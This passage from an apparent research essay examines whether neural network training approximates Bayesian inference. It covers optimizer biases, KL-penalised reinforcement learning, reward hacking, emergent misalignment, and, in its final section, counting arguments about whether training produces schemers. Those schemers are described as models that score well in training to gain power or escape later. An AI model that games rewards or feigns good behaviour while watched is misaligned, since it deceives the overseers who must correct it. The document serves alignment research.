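In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on artificial data in which one class forms a single cluster of points and the other forms two. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They proved that gradient descent makes every hidden unit use the same input, which gives a straight boundary, while sign descent uses both informative inputs and gives a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. In experiments with ordinary training, Adam also produced a bent boundary, but its test accuracy was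 only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

The gap was much larger when the test data reversed a spurious pattern in the training data. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small network to separate images of the digit 0, marked with a red patch, from images of 1 and 2, marked with a green patch. They then swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with SGD labelled 66.6% of the swapped images correctly, and the one trained with Adam labelled 86% correctly. A network that used only colour would have got every image wrong, so both had learned something about the digits.

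In another task, Vasudeva and colleagues paired a digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, the photograph always indicated the right label, and the digit indicated it 95% of the time. On the hardest group of test images, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on this group rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. The SGD network's hidden layers therefore contained much of the information about cars and trucks, but its original last layer made little use of it.

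*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) found that which optimizer relies more on shortcuts depends on the data. Evidence that SGD preferred a shortcut and Adam did not in one setting therefore does not justify concluding that they generally behave this way. The paper's experiment added a single bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that identified the digit. On images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, networks trained with SGD mostly followed the handwriting, while networks trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, networks trained with Muon were more accurate than those trained with SGD on images without the pixel. This comparison uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training, and a developer could not identify that point without test images that lack the pixel.

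The proposed explanation comes from linear networks, where gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. SGD's order of learning helps when the handwriting is the stronger pattern and hurts when the pixel is.

Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding structure that its tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through one hidden layer. The same rule applied to all 49 input-output combinations, but training covered only 14 of them. The networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for unseen combinations. The Muon network had memorised each training combination separately.

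They found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved forwards by one, two or three places, or backwards by one or three, but never backwards by two. The network trained with SGD could still count backwards by two nearly as well as forwards by two, but the one trained with Muon did so poorly.

It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports that Muon and AdamW leave visibly different patterns in the weights of a language model with half a billion parameters, but such differences don't necessarily change the model's behaviour. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are small and that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD for comparison.

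### Learning a rule or memorising examples

In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) investigated when an optimizer's advantage persists. They trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data with known rules, using SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon. In one task, each label followed one of three rules, which applied to 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. Most of the 3,124 inputs were noise.

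Muon's accuracy was about one percentage point higher than SGD's overall but 12 points higher on the rarest rule (67.6% against 55.6%). Zhang and Liu then froze the weights attached to the background noise at their random starting values, so the noise still entered the network but training could no longer adapt to it. Accuracy on the rarest rule rose to 84.4% for Muon, 84.9% for SGD and 88.6% for Adam, so Muon's lead disappeared.

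In a harder task, accuracy on the most difficult half of the examples stayed near 50%, or chance level, under all 20 optimizer settings. Freezing the weights for irrelevant inputs raised accuracy to between 68% and 71% for SGD, Adam and Muon, but removing those inputs only after training made no difference. Changing which weights could adapt had a far larger effect than changing the optimizer, so the failure probably has a cause outside the update rule.

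Zhang and Liu also tested parity, in which the label depends on whether an even or odd number of hidden signs are negative. Knowing all but one of the signs gives no clue to the answer. All three optimizers learned the rule almost perfectly with up to six signs and did no better than chance with 13 or more. In between, their accuracies differed. With ten signs, SGD reached 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%. Muon did best at the lowest step size tried, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap.

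Reliance on spurious cues also varied by task. When a spurious cue had matched the label 90% of the time in training, training with Muon gave the lowest accuracy of the three optimizers, 24.7%, on test examples where the cue and label disagreed. In the task with three rules, where the cue had matched the label only 65% of the time, Muon gave the highest accuracy on such examples, 83.4%. So knowing which optimizer a developer used is not enough to predict which features a network will rely on.

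### Are these effects second-order?

Mingard and colleagues called the differences between optimizers in their digit experiment second-order, and later results for average test error mostly support this. Vasudeva and colleagues found gaps of less than one point on ordinary artificial data. When Zhang and Liu trained a 13-layer image network on CIFAR-10, SGD, Adam and Muon scored 93.2%, 92.1% and 92.8% in a single run each.

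A small average gap can conceal a large difference on a small group of inputs. If a rule applies to 10% of examples, a 12-point advantage on those examples adds only 1.2 points to the average. If it applies to 0.1% of examples, the same advantage adds about 0.01 points, far less than the usual variation between runs.

Some of the differences could reflect how far training has progressed rather than which solution the optimizer tends to reach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* by comparing runs at the same training loss. The effect of the learning rate mostly disappeared, but the strength of Adam's scaling by past gradients still affected how training divided its updates among the weights. Matching the loss therefore does not make all optimizers equivalent.

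None of the experiments on spurious features sampled the posterior, so they do not directly test the Bayesian picture. They still constrain it, because if two optimizers start from the same distribution of weights and reach different distributions of functions, at most one can match the posterior.

The Bayesian picture can more easily account for the effect of the pixel's brightness. In a network with random weights, a brighter pixel changes the output more, so the posterior would probably also give more weight to functions that use it. It is harder to explain why SGD and Muon ended up relying on different features at the same brightness.

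### Treating the optimizer as part of the prior

A defender of the Bayesian picture can reply that the optimizer's bias toward some solutions belongs in the prior. Cortesi and colleagues use similar language, calling the optimizer an "implicit prior". Pascanu and colleagues raise a related objection to their own position, that rewriting a model in terms of different weights could have the same effect as any change of optimizer.

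Powerpropagation is a method that encourages networks to leave most weights near zero. One version replaces each weight with the square of a new weight, keeping the new weight's sign, which changes the prior over the original weights. If the new weights have a standard normal prior, about 8% of the original weights lie within 0.01 of zero, compared with 0.8% if the original weights had that prior themselves. Pascanu and colleagues show that an optimizer can have the same effect on the unmodified model if it takes smaller steps for smaller weights. A different prior can describe the resulting preference for small weights fairly well.

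Researchers may sometimes attribute biases to the optimizer that actually come from the prior. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the simple curve that each hidden unit applies to its input, and kept the training method the same. In tasks with spurious features, different activation functions steered networks towards different features of the image. On small arithmetic tasks, new activation functions could eliminate grokking. Activation functions also shape what untrained networks compute, so changing them changes the prior.

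In the two-weight example, a prior that gives a a variance of 2/3 and b a variance of 4/3 yields exactly the posterior that sign descent produces from standard random weights. But this prior matches sign descent only for training inputs in the ratio two to one. If the training example had been (1, 2), still with a target of 2, sign descent from zero would again reach (2/3, 2/3) and output 0.667 for the input (0, 1). The mean under the adjusted prior would be 0.889, which is further from 0.667 than the 0.8 given by the original prior.

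A prior that depends only on the larger of the two weights does better. If it favours small values, the posterior peaks at (2/3, 2/3) for both training examples. The peak matches, but the posterior does not reproduce the spread of solutions that sign descent reaches from random starts. This prior is also no longer the distribution that supplies the starting weights, which was the reason for choosing a particular prior.

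A fixed prior cannot describe some other effects. In Fan and Szepesvári's analysis, Adam's bias toward certain solutions changes during training, so the prior would have to depend on the length of training and the step sizes. When Adam processes one example at a time, the measure of size used to define its margin depends on the dataset. A prior is supposed to represent what holds before any data come in, so writing a separate one for each dataset would defeat its purpose.

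If the prior may depend on the data, the Bayesian claim is empty because it holds for any optimizer that fits its training data perfectly. One can run the optimizer many times, record how often it reaches each function, and use those frequencies as the prior. Every recorded function fits the data, so conditioning on the data rules none of them out, and the posterior matches the optimizer exactly. This works equally well for SGD, Muon and an optimizer designed to find the worst solution available.

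The claim becomes testable again if the same prior has to work for several datasets. In the example of circles and squares, adding a thousand more red circles would leave the posterior odds between the colour rule and the shape rule unchanged. If training found the colour rule three times out of four before the developer added them and nine times out of ten afterwards, no fixed prior over functions could explain both results. If the odds stayed at three to one, that would be evidence that a combined prior for the architecture and optimizer exists.

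Even if a combined prior worked, the Bayesian picture would be much less convenient, because developers would have to learn the prior from training runs and could no longer ignore the optimizer. To forecast which of two features a larger model will use, they would have to train many smaller models, count how many use each feature, and assume that the odds stay the same as the model grows.

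## Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in language models

The experiments that support the Bayesian picture mostly used small networks, trained from random weights until they made no errors on a fixed dataset. Developers instead train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's own answers. The prior and posterior mean something different at each stage.

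### Pretraining without a perfect fit

Pretraining usually makes about one pass over the text, and the loss never gets close to zero because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. Guess and check would therefore never return a model if it accepted only models that make no errors.

The graded posterior, proportional to p(w) × exp(−nL(w)), still exists, but tiny differences in loss dominate it. If n is ten trillion tokens and one model's average loss is a billionth lower than another's, the first model's log posterior probability rises by 10,000, enough to outweigh a local learning coefficient λ that is about 330 higher. The posterior therefore concentrates on models with almost the lowest loss the architecture can reach. But real training typically stops when the budget runs out, while the loss is still falling, so the close match on handwritten digits applies to pretraining only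 by analogy.

As Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, an exact Bayesian learner needs each example only once, because the posterior after one batch can serve as the prior for the next. The order of the examples doesn't change the final posterior, but it does change what ordinary optimizers learn, because they typically lose some of what they learned earlier when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

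### A trained model as the prior

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the distribution of random starting weights is no longer the natural prior. In principle the posterior from pretraining could take its place, but pretraining produces a single model, not a distribution. Anyone applying the Bayesian picture must therefore choose a distribution around that model, such as a Gaussian, and this choice determines which weight changes count as likely.

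An exact Bayesian learner would give a fine-tuning example no more weight than any other training example. Ten thousand examples added to billions of documents would hardly change its general predictions, though they could resolve questions that pretraining left uncertain, such as how the assistant in a chat behaves. Ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite much more of what a model learned in pretraining.

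Few studies make direct comparisons with a posterior at this scale. Sommer and Rügamer note that sampling has typically involved only millions of parameters. The largest case they list is an experiment by Duffield and colleagues, who sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in a Llama 3 model. The sampled models were better than an SGD-trained one at detecting unfamiliar text (0.95 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect), but had a higher loss on English (4.40 against 4.20). These scores don't measure how often each method produces a model with a given behaviour.

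### An exact posterior over answers

For one kind of reinforcement learning, the Bayesian reading is exact. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the model they started with. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model generates the text x, π(x) the probability under the new model, and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence, KL(π, π₀), is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts x that the new model generates. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

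Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, one rewrites the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π*. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood and β as a temperature. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

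Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and earns a reward 1 higher than the alternatives. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, to about 222 to 1, and the behaviour becomes nearly universal. With β = 1, the same reward multiplies its odds by only e, to about 1 to 36, and the behaviour stays rare.

If a developer only wants to rule some answers out, the posterior keeps the original odds among acceptable answers and gives the rest a probability of zero. The developer can sample from it by generating answers until one is acceptable, which is guess and check applied to texts instead of weights.

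This posterior describes the answers of a single model, whereas the Bayesian idealisation describes which model training produces. If developers reward answers only to coding questions, two models could match π* on every coding question and still give different medical advice. The formula does not determine which of the two training produces, so the fact that it is exact is not evidence for the function reading.

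Alignment researchers have nonetheless found the result useful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites it when discussing whether reinforcement learning merely conditions a pretrained model on getting a high reward. It also cautions that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

Stopping training early can have the same effect as a penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly under idealised learning without a penalty. If they grow by the difference in reward per unit of training time, then after time t the policy is proportional to π₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)). This is the ideal policy for a penalty with β = 1/t, so stopping at t = 10 is equivalent to using β = 0.1. Without either a penalty or an early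 stop, all the probability ends up on the answers with the highest reward.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that even the ideal policy tends to be narrow when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards. If one correct answer starts out 100 times as likely as another, it stays 100 times as likely at every value of β. Error-free data left the odds between the colour rule and the shape rule unchanged for the same reason.

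The formula can be hard to test because large rewards hide the effect of β. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score highly with an AI judge, using penalty weights β from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning high scores without good answers, at every weight. If the exploit earned a reward of 1 and started with a probability of 1%, the formula would predict this result, because the exploit would dominate even at β = 0.1. If it instead started with a probability of one in a million, the formula would predict a final probability of about 2% at β = 0.1.

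### What developers actually optimise

Many developers train reasoning models without the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from the initial model. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that drop the penalty, and two that keep it and also report large improvements. Without the penalty, the exact posterior no longer describes the target of training.

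*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent one, so the prior changes. If training reached the ideal policy before each replacement, every stage would multiply the odds by exp(r/β). In the example with β = 1, the odds after ten stages would be 222 to 1, the same as after one stage with β = 0.1. A forecaster who knew only β would badly underestimate how common the behaviour becomes.

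Developers who keep the penalty may also be optimising an objective other than the intended one. They can't sum over all possible texts, so they estimate the KL divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the way the popular method GRPO uses this estimate biases the gradient. For a one-token answer, their formula for this gradient equals the gradient of KL(π₀, π), which averages over the original model's answers instead of the new model's.

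That reversal changes the ideal policy. The table gives the final probability of a behaviour that earns 1 more reward than the alternatives, ignoring GRPO's other details.

| Starting probability | β | Intended penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 2.2% | 90.0% |

Under the intended penalty, a behaviour that starts out very rare needs a large reward to become common, whereas the starting probability hardly matters under the reversed penalty when β is 0.1. If the behaviour in the last row were dangerous, a forecast from the exact posterior would understate its final probability by a factor of about 40.

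Shah and colleagues compared four ways of applying the penalty, mainly by training two language models on mathematics problems. The only one with an unbiased gradient was stable and gave better results on both mathematics and college science questions. One of the biased versions led to collapse. Another has an average gradient of zero, so it exerts no steady pull towards the original model.

### Exploration as a source of path dependence

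All these ideal policies take for granted that training can find every answer. In practice the model has to generate an answer before it can receive a reward for it. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it turns up at least once in 10,000 samples is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Suppose the behaviour earns 1 more reward than the alternatives and β is 0.05. Its posterior odds are then about 485 to 1, so the ideal policy would use it almost all the time. But it would never appear in 99 out of 100 training runs, unless training on other answers made it more likely.

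In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so what a model learns early on can affect which behaviours it later samples and trains on. If early training raises a behaviour's probability to one in 10,000, the next 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of including it, compared with 0.01% if early training lowers the probability to one in 100 million. Two runs that differ only in their random samples can therefore train on quite different data, whereas in supervised learning they would at least have the same dataset.

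The posterior would overstate the danger of a single rare exploit in a typical run, but a developer who trained 100 models should expect about one of them to find it. If there were a thousand such exploits, each with a probability of one in a million, nearly every run would find at least one, and different runs would find different ones. A developer could then confidently predict that reward hacking would occur, but not what form it would take.

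Path dependence can also arise among solutions that are easy to find. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports that once GRPO has found a solution, it concentrates on that one and stops exploring others. Suppose two solutions earn the same reward and the original model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. A model that followed the exact posterior would keep using both at those rates. If real training reinforces whichever solution gets an early lead, 60 runs in 100 might end up using only the first and 40 only the second. The average over runs would match the posterior even though no single model did.

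### Why narrow training data can cause broad misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. For example, some language models fine-tuned on insecure code expressed, in unrelated conversations, a wish to harm humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It depends on inductive bias, because a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless would also fit the training data.

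*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a Bayesian explanation in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and gives it a distribution over what the assistant in a chat might be like. Each training example then raises the probability of the personas that would have given that answer. Suppose a malicious assistant has a prior probability of 1% and is ten times as likely as a helpful one to write a given piece of insecure code. Three independent examples of such code would raise the odds that the assistant is malicious from 1:99 to about 10:1.

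The persona account also explains inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the insecure code but change the prompts so that the user asks for it. A helpful assistant and a malicious one would then be about equally likely to write the code, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. Models trained this way did not become broadly misaligned. This result is the best evidence here for the persona account, because the answers in training are essentially the same and only how strongly they indicate a malicious assistant changes.

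A posterior over personas is still not a posterior over weights. It does not depend on how many weight settings produce a malicious persona, and someone has to guess the prior. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning. If it were, learning about the assistant's character should not change the model's predictions about a fair coin. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a pleasant task and a harmful one. It gave the outcome for the pleasant task 88% of the time and the outcome for the harmful task 1% of the time, while the pretrained model was typically close to even.

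Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They fed test prompts and training data to models before fine-tuning and measured how far apart the internal activations were. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the training data, the more malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models without the harmful fine-tuning showed almost no such trend (−0.07). The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the trend, because they averaged the scores of groups of up to 20 prompts and picked the layer with the strongest correlation, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

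A posterior over functions would predict this. In the Gaussian process from the digit experiment, training examples have the most effect on new inputs that are similar to them. But the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent, makes the same kind of prediction. The result therefore doesn't show that training is Bayesian, though it supports the idea that one can forecast how misalignment spreads.

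This finding is harder to reconcile with a simple persona account, in which the model adopts one malicious character in every context. When Li and colleagues used prompts to give models an evil persona, distance made no difference. Marks and colleagues allow the persona to vary with context, so their account can accommodate the finding, although the distances did not come from that account.

The format of the training data also affects how misaligned a model becomes. When Li and colleagues changed the format of datasets but kept the content, for example by turning medical questions into coding tasks, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They also compared the internal directions that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those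 learned from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. There may therefore be several broad misaligned solutions, in which case it would be misleading to compare the volume of a single broad solution with that of a narrow one.

Response length can have a large effect too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers equalised the lengths of the answers. The Bayesian picture allows for this sensitivity, because length is part of the data, but I would not have predicted it, even from a list of plausible personas.

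### General solutions and variation between runs

A volume argument could explain why training finds a broad solution instead of a narrow one. A model that gives bad advice only about money has to represent both the bad advice and the condition for giving it. This may require more precisely set weights, and so a higher λ, than giving bad advice everywhere. If it does, and the two solutions have equal loss, the posterior would favour the broad one. None of these experiments measured either volume, so this remains a conjecture.

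In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by changing how the step size varied during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the step size smoothly, restarted it or moved it up and down. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and clearly better behaviour on other topics. The apparent differences shrank as they collected more test answers, and no such pair with a meaningful difference remained.

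On the Bayesian picture, the schedule should matter little once the loss is equal. But all the runs started from the same pretrained weights, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may have ended in the same minimum. Low path dependence in this experiment is equally compatible with training that approximates a posterior and with an optimizer that has a strong bias of its own.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that the pretrained model influences the result of fine-tuning. On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of pretrained and misaligned models had an average correlation of 0.30. Activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. Any theory in which the starting model acts as a prior predicts some influence, but the effects also differed between training datasets.

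Reinforcement learning may produce more variation, because the outcome can depend on which answers a run happens to try. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that it can cause emergent misalignment in reasoning models too. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing personas as long as those personas offer an easy way to earn the reward. They think much longer reinforcement learning could teach goals that belong to no persona, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

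Measuring such variation takes many runs. Shah and colleagues report averages over three random seeds, which is reasonable for comparing accuracy. But if 1% of runs produced a dangerous model, a developer who did three runs would have a 97% chance of seeing none, and would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

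## Counting arguments for scheming

Even a developer who trained hundreds of models might not recognise a schemer among them, because a schemer has a reason to behave well whenever it might still be in training. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the probability of scheming by asking which goals would lead a model to do well in training. Their counting arguments claim that most of these goals belong to schemers, and conclude that training will probably produce a schemer.

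### From many possible goals to a probable schemer

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a detailed version of the counting argument. It defines a schemer as a model that understands its training process and tries to score well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. A model that flatters users only because human raters rewarded flattery is not a schemer under this definition, though it may mislead people.

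To scheme, a model must understand its situation and have goals that extend beyond the episode, and scoring well must be a good way for it to gain power. An episode is the period over which training pushes the model to earn reward. In the usual story, the model scores well so that training will not change its goals before it is free to act on them. Carlsmith is not sure this would work, since training might keep changing the model's goals even when it scores well.

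Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. Four kinds of model could do well:

| Kind of model | What it wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Gold coins in this episode | It wants them |
| Proxy goal | Something that nearly always accompanies the coins | Pursuing the proxy also yields coins |
| Reward seeker | The reward itself | Coins bring reward |
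| Schemer | Almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness | A good score helps it gain power later |

The argument then has four steps:

1. Models with the intended goal, models with a proxy goal and reward seekers all need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
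3. So there are more possible schemers that do well in training than possible non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than a human, pursues coherent goals, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on varied real-world tasks. Carlsmith does not accept the form of the counting argument in which SGD picks at random from a set of goals and those that lead to scheming vastly outnumber the rest, which would put the probability close to 100%.

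### Strict and hazy versions

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Carlsmith uses the name "strict counting argument" for the version that makes this move directly. It assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any of the individual models that do well, which amounts to the Bayesian picture with a flat prior over models.

Carlsmith compares this to guessing where someone called Bob went for dinner. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a restaurant chosen at random would probably be Chinese. But if Bob chooses the type of food first and likes Mexican best, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. SGD might similarly favour or disfavour schemers as a class.

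Training could easily overcome even an enormous ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Suppose there are 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel this advantage, and Carlsmith notes that a very large training run might involve more than a million steps.

The extra steps help only if something in training distinguishes schemers from other models. If a schemer and an honest model earn the same reward, the reward cannot favour either, just as a thousand more red circles could not separate the colour rule from the shape rule. Carlsmith expects a difference, because a schemer has to use some of its reasoning on its long-term goal and on looking for chances to escape. That could lower its score, and developers might be able to lower it further, for example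 by putting models under time pressure.

Carlsmith gives some weight to one version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, scheming deserves to be taken seriously. The number of goals matters here only as a reason to consider the possibility. By contrast, hardly anyone worries that a model might do well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, partly because this requires one very particular goal.

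Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and admits that scheming may seem plausible partly because people in the field discuss it so much. The argument is a reasonable basis for investigating scheming, but we can't use it to calculate a probability of 25% or any other figure.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely fits its training data can do almost anything on other inputs, so more networks overfit than generalise. By the same reasoning as the argument for scheming, we should expect SGD to find a network that overfits, yet trained networks usually generalise.

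They illustrate the size of the error with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the remaining problems right. If SGD picked at random from the functions that fit, the network would almost certainly not have learned to add.

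One possible explanation is that networks can't represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope rule this out by citing an experiment with poisoned networks, trained much like the one Scherlis and Belrose studied. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new images. An ordinary network trained with SGD reached 98.5% accuracy, even though poisoned networks were close to it in weight space.

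If the strict argument counts functions, the parody is a decisive objection to it. The objection requires only the observation that networks generalise, so it does not depend on the Bayesian picture.

Belrose and Pope think the comparison with overfitting also defeats the hazy argument. There seem to be many ways to overfit, so the same reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight before we saw any results. Carlsmith replied that giving it that weight would have been reasonable. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Learning that Bob played golf instead of going to a cinema would tell us little about where he ate.

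This reply shows that one failed counting argument does not discredit all of them, but the analogy understates the problem for the scheming argument. Golf and dinner involve separate preferences, whereas overfitting and scheming both concern how the same training process generalises. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who also criticises the counting argument, stresses this similarity. If counting functions fails completely for ordinary generalisation, we need some reason to trust it for goals.

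Belrose and Pope go further and conclude that scheming is very unlikely, putting the probability that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. For that to be right, the bias that makes networks generalise would also have to work against schemers, and Carlsmith asks what that bias is. A preference for models that behave consistently would not be enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

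One reason Belrose and Pope give is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is a claim about the prior or the optimizer, so the critics also depend on an account of inductive bias. The claim is also fairly weak evidence about language models, which already respond very differently to instructions that differ only by the word "not".

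### Why the choice of what to count matters

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it assigns depend on how the outcomes are divided. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", for example, gives any event a probability of 50%.

Bertrand's paradox, which they also cite, shows that the problem can arise even when the possibilities are divided carefully. The paradox concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. If one picks the line's two endpoints at random, the chance is one in three. If one picks a random point on a random radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance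 is one in two. If one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, the chance is one in four. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line.

The odds between the colour rule and the shape rule also depend on what one counts. They are even if one counts functions, but three to one in favour of the colour rule if one counts weight settings.

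A defender could reply that goals are the right thing to count because they are more fundamental than behaviour. If a network had a general planner and a separate slot for its goal, perhaps any goal would be equally likely to fill the slot. Belrose and Pope object that this separation is inefficient, because the planner would have to keep information that is useless for the current goal. They expect networks to learn habits that depend on context, which people may or may not describe as pursuing a goal. Carlsmith responds that humans do act on explicit goals, as when someone books a flight because they want to go to New York, and that an AI might do the same.

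Even if a network did have a goal slot, all the possible goals might not be equally likely. Training would fill the slot, and it could favour some goals just as it favours some functions.

### Counting programs or weight settings

Evan Hubinger, who gave an earlier counting argument in a talk on deceptive alignment, agrees that counting functions is a mistake. He objects to the parody because he thinks one should count the ways of implementing each function. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one line passes through them all, but infinitely many other functions also pass through the points and differ from the line in between. Counting functions therefore favours memorising the points, but counting programs doesn't, because a great many programs compute the line.

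Suppose, for example, that every program is 1,000 bits long and the computer ignores any bits that the program doesn't need. A rule for the line takes 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2^900 programs compute it. A program that stores each point separately takes 600 bits. The other 400 can determine what it does between the points, so there are at most 2^400 programs of this kind, even if each computes a different function. A random program that fits the data is therefore at least 2^500 times as likely to draw the line as to memorise the points.

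This count predicts generalisation, so the parody does not refute it. A comment published with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that counting and simplicity then describe the same thing, because a simple rule leaves more bits free and so has a larger count. The prediction now depends on the claim that neural networks, like such programs, give simple functions a larger share of the prior. The sampling experiments on small networks provide some evidence for this claim.

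Neural network training adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure rather than searching over programs, so the relevant quantity is the share of weight space that produces each kind of model. Hubinger accepts that counting weight settings is legitimate, but thinks nobody understands weight space well enough to do it effectively. He also considers the Gaussian-process approximation that Mingard and colleagues used legitimate, though it is hard to connect with high-level properties such as deception.

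Turner thinks this leaves the argument with almost no force. Although it is easy to list goals that a schemer might have, it is very hard to estimate how much of weight space produces a schemer. Anyone who could do that could probably make a fundamental contribution to the theory of generalisation. Turner's criticism applies to models that go through pretraining and light fine-tuning on human feedback, not to systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents.

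Turner also doubts that Hubinger's original argument was about weights. In the talk, Hubinger said there is essentially only one model that wants exactly what its designers want for the same reasons they do. This can't be true of weight settings, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function. A layer with 1,024 units, like those in the digit experiment, has about 10^2,640 possible orderings.

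The objection is correct, but reordering hidden units would not by itself change the odds. If all the units differ, a schemer's hidden units can be ordered in as many ways as an honest model's, so this factor cancels. The odds change only if schemers and honest models differ in how many of their weights can vary without changing what they do.

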